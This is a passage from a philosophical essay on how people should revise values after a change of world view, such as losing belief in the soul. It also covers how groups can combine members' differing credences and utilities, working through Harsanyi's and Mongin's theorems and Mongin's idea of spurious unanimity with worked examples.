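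She might decide that bodily continuity was never worth caring about, since it does not appear in fundamental physics. Wei Dai calls this selective nihilism and warns against it. People seem to value continuity of both body and mind. Many would hesitate to enter a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere, and would also refuse a series of small changes that left them with a different character. If absence from fundamental physics is a reason to stop valuing bodily continuity, it is just as good a reason to stop caring about pain and happiness. Wei Dai would rather people kept all their apparent values until someone understands how to handle ontological crises in general. Someone who drops a value by mistake and lives without it for long enough may never recover it.

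The argument works against anyone who drops a value only because its object isn't basic. It is a weaker defense of a value whose object turns out not to exist at any level. Pain is real even if physicists can do without the word, but curses don't exist at all. The advice to keep everything also doesn't help Nora much, because she has to choose an option and a different one is best under each reading of her value.

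Wei Dai takes more seriously the possibility that no solution exists for any of our values. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy them.

### Death without a self

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a person's identity over time consists only of physical and psychological continuity, with no soul or other extra fact behind it. These connections come in degrees, so a person may have reason to care less about a distant future self with whom she will have little in common. Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared, his death seemed less bad to him, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's.

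Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, distinguishes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that it would be rational to care less about death, and the other is that thinking about identity will actually make people care less.

Mark Johnston attacked the first claim with an argument much like Wei Dai's. If identity doesn't matter because it consists of continuities, then nothing matters, because everything consists of particles that have no ethical importance. Parfit replied that these are different relations. The concept of identity includes the fact that it consists of these continuities, whereas nobody could discover particles by analysing the concept of a person. An arrangement of particles can therefore have a value that the particles lack. The reply avoids nihilism, but Wilkinson reports Patrick Hummel's worry that if Parfit has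 only redescribed death, it is unclear why the new description should comfort anyone. Wilkinson adds that the view could make death more frightening, since someone who thinks of her life as a succession of selves might feel that she dies many times.

Parfit's evidence for the second claim was his own experience. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) looked for the effect in Tibetan Buddhists, whose doctrine denies that any self persists through life. They compared monks and nuns from monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

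Participants rated how similar they would be to their current selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that a core self stays the same throughout life. On a checklist of reasons not to fear death, they could tick the statement that no self stays the same over time. A questionnaire on what frightened them about dying in a year's time included four items on the destruction of the self, also scored from 1 to 7.

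In the last task, participants imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. In each of ten questions, they could keep the dose or let a stranger have it. The stranger would gain anything from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Similarity to future self | Belief in core self | Ticked "no self" | Fear of self's destruction | Always kept the medicine |
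|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
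| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | – | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | – |

The researchers had expected the monastics to be the least afraid and the most generous, but found the opposite. Sixty monastics answered the questions about the self, 300 answered the questions about fear, and 240 did the medicine task. The monastics' greater fear concerned only the destruction of the self. On the whole questionnaire, which also covered concerns such as the effect on one's family, they scored about the same as most other groups.

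Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics accepted the doctrine but still felt they had a self. Remembering a first kiss makes it seem that you were there, whatever you believe about selves. If the doctrine had removed only their belief that a self continues into the next life, death would threaten the only self they still felt they had. Buddhist philosophers hold that argument can remove a belief in the self but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of one, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

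Wilkinson suggests that another part of monastic life, such as regular meditation on dying, might raise anxiety. *Death and Happiness*, a 2025 study of Tibetan practice, would fit with this. It reports that practitioners fear death because they understand it intimately, and use it to work against desire and attachment. The other rows of the table are also evidence against the doctrine being the cause. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese were much less likely than Americans or Hindus to believe in a core self, but the four populations did not differ significantly in their fear of its destruction. If denying the self reliably raised or lowered this fear, they should have differed.

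The checklist is harder to interpret. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time, although they believed in a core self almost as strongly as the Americans did. Some participants may have ticked whatever sounded comforting.

The study also tests Parfit's claim only indirectly, because it compares people from different traditions at one time, whereas Parfit described what happened when he changed his mind. According to *So It Goes*, he connected the belief in an enduring self with fear "not of near but of distant death", and a death one year away is fairly near. This only partly defends his claim, because the monastics reported little connection even to the near future. They all gave a rating of zero for five years ahead and averaged 6.1 over the three periods, so their average rating for the coming week was at most about 18 out of 100.

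Accepting that things are impermanent may matter more than believing it. *Embracing change*, a 2025 study, compared awareness and acceptance of impermanence in long-term users of the psychedelic ayahuasca and non-users. Differences in acceptance statistically accounted for the groups' differences in fear of death. But the users were also more inclined to see death as a passage than as annihilation. This kind of comparison also cannot show that acceptance reduces fear.

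### People who leave a religion

Loss of faith is a more common change of world view. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel et al., 2021) compares people who had left a religion with people who had stayed and people who had never had one. Its data come from a group of Americans surveyed four times between adolescence and their mid-to-late twenties.

Gayman (2021) writes in *‘Residue effect’*, a university news report on the study, that people who had left religion still had very similar values to those who had stayed. The researchers' own account, in ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?*, is more qualified. They found a "stairstep" pattern, in which people who had stayed were significantly more likely than those who had left to support values such as security, conformity, tradition and benevolence.

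This is good evidence that leaving a religion does not usually disrupt a person's values. It is weaker evidence about ontological crises, because someone can stop calling herself a Catholic and still believe in God and the soul. The categories are also broad, so they can miss some changes. A woman may value benevolence as much as ever but no longer know what to make of her wish that her mother's soul should be at peace. She may also have kept her values because she kept her habits and friends, without working out how those values fit her new beliefs.

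People also tend to have time to adjust. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* followed a group of British parents and found that their answers about belief in God changed between "yes" and "not sure", or between "not sure" and "no", much more often than between "yes" and "no". Someone who is not sure still gives some credence to both views, so she can keep using her old values while she thinks about what would replace them.

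### Do values converge as the picture improves?

These studies describe what people do, but people could be doing it badly. In *Science-informed normativity*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo approaches the question of correctness by asking what would happen if people kept restating their values in better and better ontologies. If they ended up with similar values wherever they started, that would support the idea that there are moral facts to find. If small differences at the start led to large ones at the end, that would count against the idea.

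Ngo gives one example in which a change of world view brings two people's values closer together and one in which it moves them apart. In the first, an egoist and a utilitarian who values everyone's pleasure equally both come to accept Parfit's view of identity. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but the egoist no longer has a single future self to favour. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would start to care about people who are only partly him, which would bring him closer to the utilitarian. In the second, two people who both refuse to coerce anyone come to see the mind as a collection of parts that want different things. One of them decides that using guilt to force himself to work is also coercion, and the other disagrees.

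The restatement has to be reasonable, or any conclusion could follow. Ngo's example of an unreasonable one is to pretend that the old ontology is still true and act on the old values. The nurse does something close to this every day, though with better predictions. It works well for her patients, but it would work badly for Nora at the copying machine. Keeping the old picture seems reasonable when the decision doesn't depend on anything that picture leaves out.

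Many values may not need restating. People did not stop loving their children when they learned that children consist of atoms, which suggests the love never depended on a theory of what children are. Wilkinson retells a story about Satsujo, an eighteenth-century Buddhist disciple who wept for her dead granddaughter. When a neighbour told her that an enlightened woman should not carry on like that, she called him a fool and said her tears were better for the girl than incense, flowers and lamps.

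This objection greatly reduces the number of values at risk, but some remain. Someone who pays for prayers to shorten her father's time in purgatory wants something that makes no sense if souls don't exist. It can also be hard to tell in advance which values depend on a belief. A believer may say that human life would be worthless without souls, then lose her belief and find that she values people as much as before.

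### Four answers for someone who has lost belief in the soul

Clara used to believe that every person has an immortal soul. Her father has dementia, and a drug would end his nightly terrors but erase his few remaining memories. As a believer, she would have agreed to it at once, because it would reduce his suffering and couldn't harm his soul. Now she thinks there are no souls. She still loves her father, so the objection about values that never depended on metaphysics applies to her. But she has to decide what keeping *him* safe means if he has no soul.

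**The best available successor.** The philosopher David Lewis held that a theory defines its own terms by describing what they refer to. Let $T(x)$ list everything Clara believed about the thing she called her father's soul. Then

$$\text{soul} = \text{the } x \text{ such that } T(x)$$

and if nothing fits the whole list, the term can refer to whatever comes near enough. Suppose that Clara's list had four entries. The soul feels things, it carries memory and character, dementia leaves it intact, and it survives death. Her father's capacity to feel fits the first and third entries. His memory and character fit only the second. The capacity to feel wins by two to one, so she should agree to the drug.

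But if she had listed memory and character separately, the result would have been a tie. Some entries may also matter more than others. If Clara thinks that surviving death was the whole point of having a soul, then nothing is close enough to count as one, and "soul" refers to nothing. Even if one candidate clearly fit best, that would settle only what the word refers to. She could accept that the capacity to feel is the nearest thing to a soul and still not value it as she valued souls, just as nobody starts to value electricity because it resembles caloric.

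An old concept can have several equally good successors in a new world view. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" did not refer definitely to either of two quantities that relativity separates, only one of which grows with speed. A claim about mass that is true on both readings can still count as true. If "soul" is like this, Clara gets a definite answer whenever the successors agree. Keeping her father warm and speaking to him gently are good for him on either reading. But the drug is good for him if he is whatever feels the terror, and bad for him if he is his memory and character, so neither choice is definitely better.

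Indeterminacy may allow Clara to use either reading, but she needs to be consistent once she has chosen one. Suppose that on Monday she goes by his capacity to feel and agrees to the drug. On Tuesday she goes by his memory, and spends her money on someone to look through old photographs with him instead of on a night nurse. After the drug, the photographs bring back no memories, and he has no nurse to comfort him. The drug with the nurse would have been better for his feelings and no worse for his memory.

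*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, by Wei Dai, includes two positions on which there is no fact about what Clara ought to value or how she should repair her values. If either is right, she can only think about what she wants until she makes up her mind.

These two positions differ over whether Clara's thinking would always reach the same conclusion. If it would, she can reasonably call the result her real values. If not, the result might depend on the order in which she came across the arguments, or on whether she had drunk coffee first. She might settle on memory if she began by reading her father's old letters, or on feeling if she began by sitting up with him through a bad night, and she could still hold either conclusion after all her later thinking.

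She does not have to choose out of nothing, because she still has her kindness and her knowledge of what he used to want.

**Facts about how to resolve the crisis.** Another of Wei Dai's alternatives is that no values are right for everyone, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and confused values into proper preferences. These might include facts about the right way to deal with an ontological crisis. On this view, Clara could think as long as she liked, reach a stable answer, and still be wrong about her own values. Wei Dai argues that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational.

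It may not be so strange. Logic can show that three beliefs are inconsistent without showing which of them to give up.

Some facts of this kind seem plausible. Ngo thinks most people would call it irrational to deny that souls are a meaningful concept while claiming to value people's souls. He also says that people who reject the requirements of rationality may find that others can exploit them through a series of bets. That would count against Clara if she kept paying to protect her father's soul. It does not help her with the drug, because she could consistently hold either of the remaining values. Ngo expects to learn more about what rationality requires, but to find that no complete account exists. Wei Dai has written that finding the right way to reflect on values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can make progress. The solution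 would have to be convincing enough for everyone to eventually agree with it.

Until someone finds such facts, the indeterminacy view seems to describe Clara's position best. Her old value settles much about how to treat her father, but not whether to give him the drug, so she has to choose. If her brother has lost the same belief and chooses memory while she chooses feeling, neither is necessarily mistaken, but they still have to give the doctor one answer.

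## Why can the preferences of people with different beliefs not simply be added up?

Clara and her brother no longer believe in souls, and they give the same odds on what the drug will do to their father. They differ only in what they value. A well-known theorem supports adding up people's utilities in such cases, but it does not apply to Ada and Ben, who also disagree about whether the ancestors' spirits exist.

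### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem relies on the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. A version called Pareto indifference covers ties: if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group should be as well. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group that ranks options by expected utility, as all its members do, with everyone using the same probabilities. If the group respects Pareto indifference, its utility for any outcome $x$ must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

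$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + b$$

Suppose giving the drug is worth 4 to Clara and 0 to her brother, withholding it is worth 0 to her and 4 to him, and a half dose is worth 2 to each. A coin toss between giving and withholding the drug has an expected utility of 2 for both of them, so each is indifferent between the toss and the half dose, and the pair should be too. Because the pair also ranks options by expected utility, the half dose's value to the pair must be exactly midway between the values of giving and withholding the drug. The same reasoning with other odds and outcomes shows that the pair's utility must be a weighted sum of Clara's and her brother's.

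The theorem does not determine the weights, though stronger versions of the Pareto principle require them to be positive. It also rules out fairness as a reason to prefer the half dose.

The assumption of shared probabilities is easy to overlook. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's group chooses between lotteries with given odds, so its members cannot disagree about them. They add that in politics nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, and people argue about how to get them. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) notes that it is unclear whether objective probabilities exist for one-off events, such as a war in 2060. The same seems true of whether spirits exist. Subjective expected utility theory therefore lets each person use her own credences, which may differ between rational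 people.

### The impossibility when credences differ

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a procedure to combine members' credences into group credences and, separately, their utilities into group utilities. They required the group to adopt any credence that all its members share, and never to violate the Pareto principle. They proved that only dictatorial procedures for credences meet these conditions, meaning that the group copies one member's credences whatever the others believe.

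Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming separate procedures. He took a single group whose members had given preferences and looked for any group preference that satisfied both subjective expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. If the members differ enough, the group must adopt one member's credences or one member's utilities. A stronger Pareto principle also requires the group to side with any member who has a definite preference when nobody else objects. Under that principle and similar assumptions, no suitable group preference exists.

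*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory* (Mongin 1996) restates the problem in a framework where outcomes can include lotteries with agreed odds, which allows a short proof. Let $p_i(s)$ be member $i$'s credence in state $s$ and $u_i$ their utility function, and let $P(s)$ and $u$ be the group's. An option $f$ brings the outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$, so member $i$ values it at $\sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s))$ and the group values it at $\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$. Harsanyi's reasoning about coin tosses applies to whole options, so the group's value for an option must be a weighted sum of the members' values, plus a constant.

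Now choose some reference outcome and set everyone's utility for it to zero, including the group's. Take an option that brings $x$ in state $s$ and the reference outcome in every other state. Only the terms for $s$ remain:

$$P(s)\,u(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x)$$

This has to hold for every state and every outcome. Adding it up over all the states gives $u(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$, because each person's credences sum to 1. Multiplying that result by $P(s)$ and subtracting the equation above gives

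$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[P(s) - p_i(s)\bigr]\,u_i(x) = 0$$

Suppose the members' utilities are linearly independent, so no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others'. The left-hand side can then be zero for every outcome only if each term $w_i\,[P(s) - p_i(s)]$ is zero. So every member either has a weight of zero or has the same credences as the group. Ada gives the spirits a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives them 0.1, so they can't both match the group, and at least one of the cousins must have a weight of zero.

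This result depends on the assumption that the group's utility $u(x)$ is the same in every state. If it could vary with the state, the equation for $P(s)\,u(x)$ could hold with positive weights for everyone.

The proof also needs outcomes that can occur in every state. "The ancestors enjoy the rite" cannot occur in a world without spirits, and *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) sets such cases aside. Ordinary outcomes, such as who inherits the family house, are enough for the proof if the family ranks options like "Ada gets the house if spirits exist, and otherwise Ben does". But nobody could carry out that option without first finding out whether spirits exist. If no observation can settle the dispute, the family will never face many of the options the theorem relies on. But they do face the option of holding the rite, and it can cause the same conflict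 on its own.

### The rite in numbers

Suppose Ada would be glad to hold the rite if the ancestors are there to enjoy it. If they are not, she would hate having spent the day talking to nobody and teaching the children to do the same. Ben would enjoy the rite as a family party if there are no spirits. If there are, he thinks the rite would place the family under their authority, which he would hate just as much. The table gives their utilities on a common scale, with zero for not holding the rite.

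| | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite held, spirits exist | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Rite held, no spirits | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| No rite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cousin works out the expected utility of the rite with his or her own credences:

$$EU_{\text{Ada}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$$

$$EU_{\text{Ben}} = 0.1 \times (-5) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.4$$

Both cousins vote for the rite, so by the Pareto principle the family should hold it. Yet the total is −4 whether or not spirits exist, so a family that gave the cousins equal weight would reject the rite however likely it thought spirits were to exist. It could approve the rite only if it gave one cousin more than five times the weight of the other. By the theorem, it would then violate the Pareto principle on some other option, unless it ignored one cousin completely.

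Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the cousins' conflicting beliefs offset their conflicting values. If they shared a credence, Ada would want the rite only if that credence was above 5/6 and Ben only if it was below 1/6, so they could never both want the rite.

Gilboa and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, losing −5, and calling off the duel 0. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.1 from fighting.

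Much smaller disagreements are enough to cause the same problem. Suppose Ben's credence that the spirits exist is 0.8 instead of 0.1, and the cousins have a spinner that they agree will land on red with probability 0.6. Ada's credence that spirits exist and the spinner lands on red is 0.54, while Ben's is 0.48. If both want the house, they will both prefer "Ada gets it if spirits exist and the spinner lands on red, and otherwise Ben does" to the same arrangement with their names swapped. A family that does not mind which of them gets the house has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but the Pareto principle requires it to prefer the first. Mongin shows that in Leonard Savage's version of subjective expected utility theory, where events can be divided as finely as one likes, any difference in credences produces infinitely many cases like this, provided only that the two people rank some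 pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

### Does the cousins' agreement count for anything?

Mongin argues that a spurious agreement gives an outside observer, such as a policymaker, no reason to endorse what people have agreed on. He thinks the observer needs reasons for her judgement, and that people's preference for something is not itself a reason, since it may express only their tastes. If she claims to be acting on the Pareto principle, she cannot add reasons of her own, so she has to rely on theirs. Ada wants the rite because she thinks the ancestors will probably enjoy it, and Ben wants it because he thinks there are probably no ancestors to obey. The observer cannot accept both reasons, and the cousins' agreement does not help her choose between them. She might still favour the rite, but she would need other grounds for doing so.

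Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the old way of life to disappear, and expects the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to make that happen. Everyone else treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree to it, and both groups do. Mongin holds that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay.

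Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. In his second version of the story, everybody knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics support it because they want the old way of life to end, sentimentalists support it because they want to help the poor, and each group puts up with the other result. Mongin thinks that the observer should not endorse this agreement either. But many ordinary compromises have this form. Two friends may choose a restaurant because one loves the food and tolerates the noise, while the other loves the noise and tolerates the food. Neither is mistaken, and both will get what they expect. Ada and Ben cannot both get what they expect from the rite, and this seems a better reason to doubt their agreement than the difference in their reasons.

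Even when people agree on a probability, adopting it can mislead an observer. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each is then asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number was certainly even.

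If the two had told each other their answers, they would have worked this out. Mongin links the example to a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976: two people who start with the same credences must agree if their current credences are common knowledge. Ada and Ben know each other's credences and still disagree. If they are rational in Aumann's sense, they must have started with different credences, and there may be no hidden evidence for an observer to uncover.

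There is still a case for respecting the cousins' agreement. Mongin accepts that democratic sovereignty, the principle that citizens should get what they unanimously decide, looks hard to object to. He distinguishes it from the Pareto principle because people can vote for something they do not prefer. But Ada and Ben do prefer the rite, and no outside observer is deciding for them. Both would want to break a family rule that cancelled it. The total of −4 also assumes that the cousins' utilities are on a common scale, and some people doubt that utilities can be compared in this way. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

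People who disagree about metaphysics may never find out who was wrong, which makes it harder to say whether anyone has been harmed. By breakfast one of the gentlemen is dead, so it is obvious that he was wrong. After the rite, Ada can go on believing that she pleased her grandmother, and Ben that he went to a harmless party. One of them has suffered a loss of 5 only if a person can be worse off because of a fact that she never discovers. Anyone who thinks that well-being depends entirely on experience should give the cousins +1 each.

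The agreement is also fragile if the cousins care about each other. By Ada's credences, the rite has an expected utility for Ben of

$$0.9 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 1 = -4.4$$

and Ben's credences give the same figure for Ada. If Ada counted Ben's utility at even a tenth of her own, she would value the rite at $0.4 - 0.44 = -0.04$ and vote against it. The cousins both want the rite only because each is nearly indifferent to what he or she believes it will do to the other. If they go ahead on those terms, their agreement seems a good reason for the rest of the family not to stop them, but a poor reason for an aunt to pay for it.

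### Imprecise credences do not remove the problem

Few people have an exact credence in spirits. Ada might say only that hers lies between 0.6 and 0.95. In Truman Bewley's model, she ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every credence in her range. If neither option passes this test, she withholds judgement.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues about groups of people who each have a range of credences. As before, the Pareto principle makes group utility a weighted sum. The group's range of credences must also lie inside the range of every member with a positive weight. If Ben's range runs from 0.05 to 0.7, the family can give both cousins a positive weight by using credences between 0.6 and 0.7, where their ranges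 overlap. If Ben's range stops at 0.5, the cousins' ranges do not overlap, so one cousin gets a weight of zero.

This looks like progress, since people with wide ranges will often overlap. Nakamura shows that the progress disappears if plausibility comes in degrees. In his model, a person assigns every possible credence $p$ a penalty $c(p)$, which is zero for those she finds most plausible and larger for the others. She ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$ if, for every $p$,

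$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + c(p) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))$$

An implausible credence can therefore stop $f$ from being ranked at least as high as $g$ only if $f$ does much worse than $g$ under it. Nakamura assumes that the group also has preferences of this kind, that utilities have no upper or lower limit, and that each person prefers some outcome to another when everyone else is indifferent between the two. The Pareto principle then implies that the group's penalty for each credence $p$ is at least $w_i\,c_i(p)$ for every member $i$. The group's penalty must be zero for some credence, because otherwise the group could rank an option at least as high as one that was better in every state. Everyone with a positive weight must therefore find that credence most plausible.

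A tiny difference is enough to prevent this. Let $p$ now be the credence in spirits, and suppose Ada's penalty is $10(p-0.51)^2$ and Ben's is $10(p-0.49)^2$. If each has a weight of one half, the family's penalty must be at least $5(p-0.51)^2$ and at least $5(p-0.49)^2$. Both bounds are 0.0005 at $p = 0.5$, and one of them is larger at any other credence. The family's penalty is therefore never zero, so it has to ignore one of the two cousins.

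In practice, however, the family could come very close to respecting them both. If its penalty were $10(p-0.5)^2$, the family would sometimes refuse to endorse an option that both cousins endorsed, but an extra 0.001 units of utility for that option would always be enough for the family to endorse it. A small disagreement makes it impossible to respect unanimity perfectly, but in this case the violations can be small.

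Nakamura also shows that two weaker principles impose the same restriction on the group as his main theorem. One is that the group respects unanimity about outcomes that are certain, and the other is that it respects each person's preferences between options that matter only to that person. Suppose the cousins are spending their own pocket money, and neither cares what the other buys. A candle for the ancestors is worth 1 to either of them if spirits exist and 0 if not. A book is worth 0.8 to Ada and 0.2 to Ben. Ada prefers the candle because her credence in spirits is 0.9, and Ben prefers the book because his is 0.1. The family needs a credence of at least 0.8 to endorse Ada's choice, but at most 0.2 to endorse Ben's. It can let them both buy what they like, but then it is no longer acting on a single credence. Spurious unanimity cannot be the only source of the problem, because the cousins'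 values do not conflict here and so their beliefs have no conflict to cancel out.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, return to Bewley's model and examine a different principle, that a group should not rank one option at least as high as another if nobody in it does. They again assume linearly independent utilities. Under this principle, a group can count the utilities of more than one person only if those people all have the same exact credence, not just the same range of credences.

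In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in the first of two possible states, and these values are swapped in the second. Both put the probability of the first state between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she cannot rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. Bob cannot either, because he expects 10 from the reform at 0.2. The principle then implies that the group cannot rank the status quo that high. But the average of their utilities for the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weighted them equally would favour the status quo whatever probabilities it gave the two states.

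A much narrower range, from 0.49 to 0.51, would cause the same problem. A reform worth 1 to one politician and −1.02 to the other would produce it, because each would expect to gain about 0.01 at the end of the range that favored them.

This result is less worrying than Nakamura's because the principle behind it is harder to accept. Kurata and Nakamura defend the principle by arguing that people who withhold judgement have some reason for doing so, which the group should not ignore. But Ann and Bob have each only declined to rule out the reform, and they relied on opposite ends of the same range to do so. Kurata and Nakamura regard this as spurious unanimity too, and restrict the principle to cases where people rank the relevant outcomes alike.

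## Which rules for combining beliefs and values remain, and what do they recommend?

Mongin's impossibility theorem relies on a Pareto principle that applies to every unanimous preference, whatever beliefs lie behind it. Economists have since proposed several narrower principles, under which a family can give both cousins a say. The rite is a good test of these principles because Ada and Ben both vote for it, although its total value to them is −4 whether or not spirits exist.

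Suppose the cousins are also considering a dinner at which Ada would read a prayer to the ancestors. She would be delighted if the ancestors hear it and embarrassed if nobody is there to hear it. Ben likes the food and doesn't mind the prayer.

| | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner held, spirits exist | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Dinner held, no spirits | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| No dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

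With her credence of 0.9, Ada expects 2.5 from the dinner. Ben expects 1 whatever he believes, so both want this too.

### Agreement on probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues, in their 2004 paper, apply the Pareto principle only to options whose results depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent as well. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when it combines utilities and credences separately, each by a weighted sum:

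$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) \qquad P(E) = \sum_i v_i\,p_i(E), \quad \sum_i v_i = 1$$

The second formula is linear pooling. A member's belief weight $v_i$ need not equal his or her utility weight $w_i$.

Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also restricts what the group believes when its members disagree. Suppose the cousins also disagree about whether the family house needs a new roof. Ada gives this a credence of 0.1, and Ben, who is a builder, gives it 0.9. They toss a coin for their grandmother's ring. On heads, Ada gets it if spirits exist, and on tails, she gets it if the house needs a new roof. Otherwise Ben gets it. Each cousin thinks Ada has an even chance of getting the ring, so each is indifferent between this arrangement and the same one with the names swapped. A family that cares who gets the ring can also be indifferent only if its credences in the two claims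 add up to 1. If it follows Ada on spirits, with a credence of 0.9, it must therefore follow her on the roof as well, with 0.1. The weight on each member's beliefs has to be the same for every subject, even if one member knows much more about some subjects.

The cousins' votes for the rite don't bind the family under this condition, because the cousins disagree about the probability of spirits. The family has to use its combined figures instead. With equal weights, its credence is 0.5 and the rite has an expected utility of −2, so the family rejects the rite. An average of the cousins' credences can't exceed 0.9, and even at 0.9 the family would approve the rite only if Ada's utilities counted more than eleven times as much as Ben's.

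The theorem allows negative weights, which could make the family more confident than either cousin. Gilboa and colleagues mention stronger conditions that rule out negative weights. In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Billot and Qu (2020) obtain averages without negative weights from their belief-proof Pareto condition, which restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. If the reasonable credences in spirits run from 0.1 to 0.9, no credence in that range would make both cousins want the rite, so their votes don't oblige the family to hold it.

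People can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines people who all expect Brexit to harm the British economy, some because they believe the government's advisers correctly predicted harm, and others because they believe the advisers wrongly predicted none. The 2004 condition would count this as agreement. People may also agree only because they have not shared their private information, as in Mongin's urn example. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the condition can then force a group to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop if they shared what they knew. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool the information for them.

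### A single credence that would satisfy everyone

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, don't construct a credence for the group at all. They only test whether a change that everyone wants is a real improvement. A change from option $g$ to option $f$ passes if everyone it affects prefers $f$ by their own credences, and if there is also some single credence $p_0$ under which they would all still prefer it:

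$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(f(s)) > \sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(g(s)) \quad \text{for every affected person } i$$

Nobody has to hold $p_0$. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 0.3 but will supply the million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain $0.3 \times 5 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.8$ million. Both would want the deal if they shared Agnes's credence, so it passes. If two people bet on the price of oil only because they expect different prices, the bet fails, because under any shared credence one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

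The rite also fails, because Ada would need a credence above 5/6 and Ben would need one below 1/6. The dinner passes, because Ada wants it at any credence above 0.4 and Ben wants it at any credence.

The test doesn't require asking anyone for a credence. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable $p_0$ exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected people, the weighted total is higher under $f$ than under $g$ in at least one state. Equal weights are enough to rule out the rite, because its total is negative in both states.

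But the result depends on which states are on the list. Suppose someone adds the possibility that spirits exist and ask nothing of the living, and that the rite would then be worth 1 to each cousin. Both cousins would want the rite if they were certain of this, so the rite now passes the test, even if neither gives the new possibility more than 0.02. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that restricting $p_0$ to averages of people's actual credences would protect the test against irrelevant states. They leave it unrestricted because, when people disagree, some of them must be wrong and all of them may be. That is reasonable for disagreements about oil prices, but in metaphysics it makes the test very easy to pass, since anyone can describe a possible world in which everybody gains.

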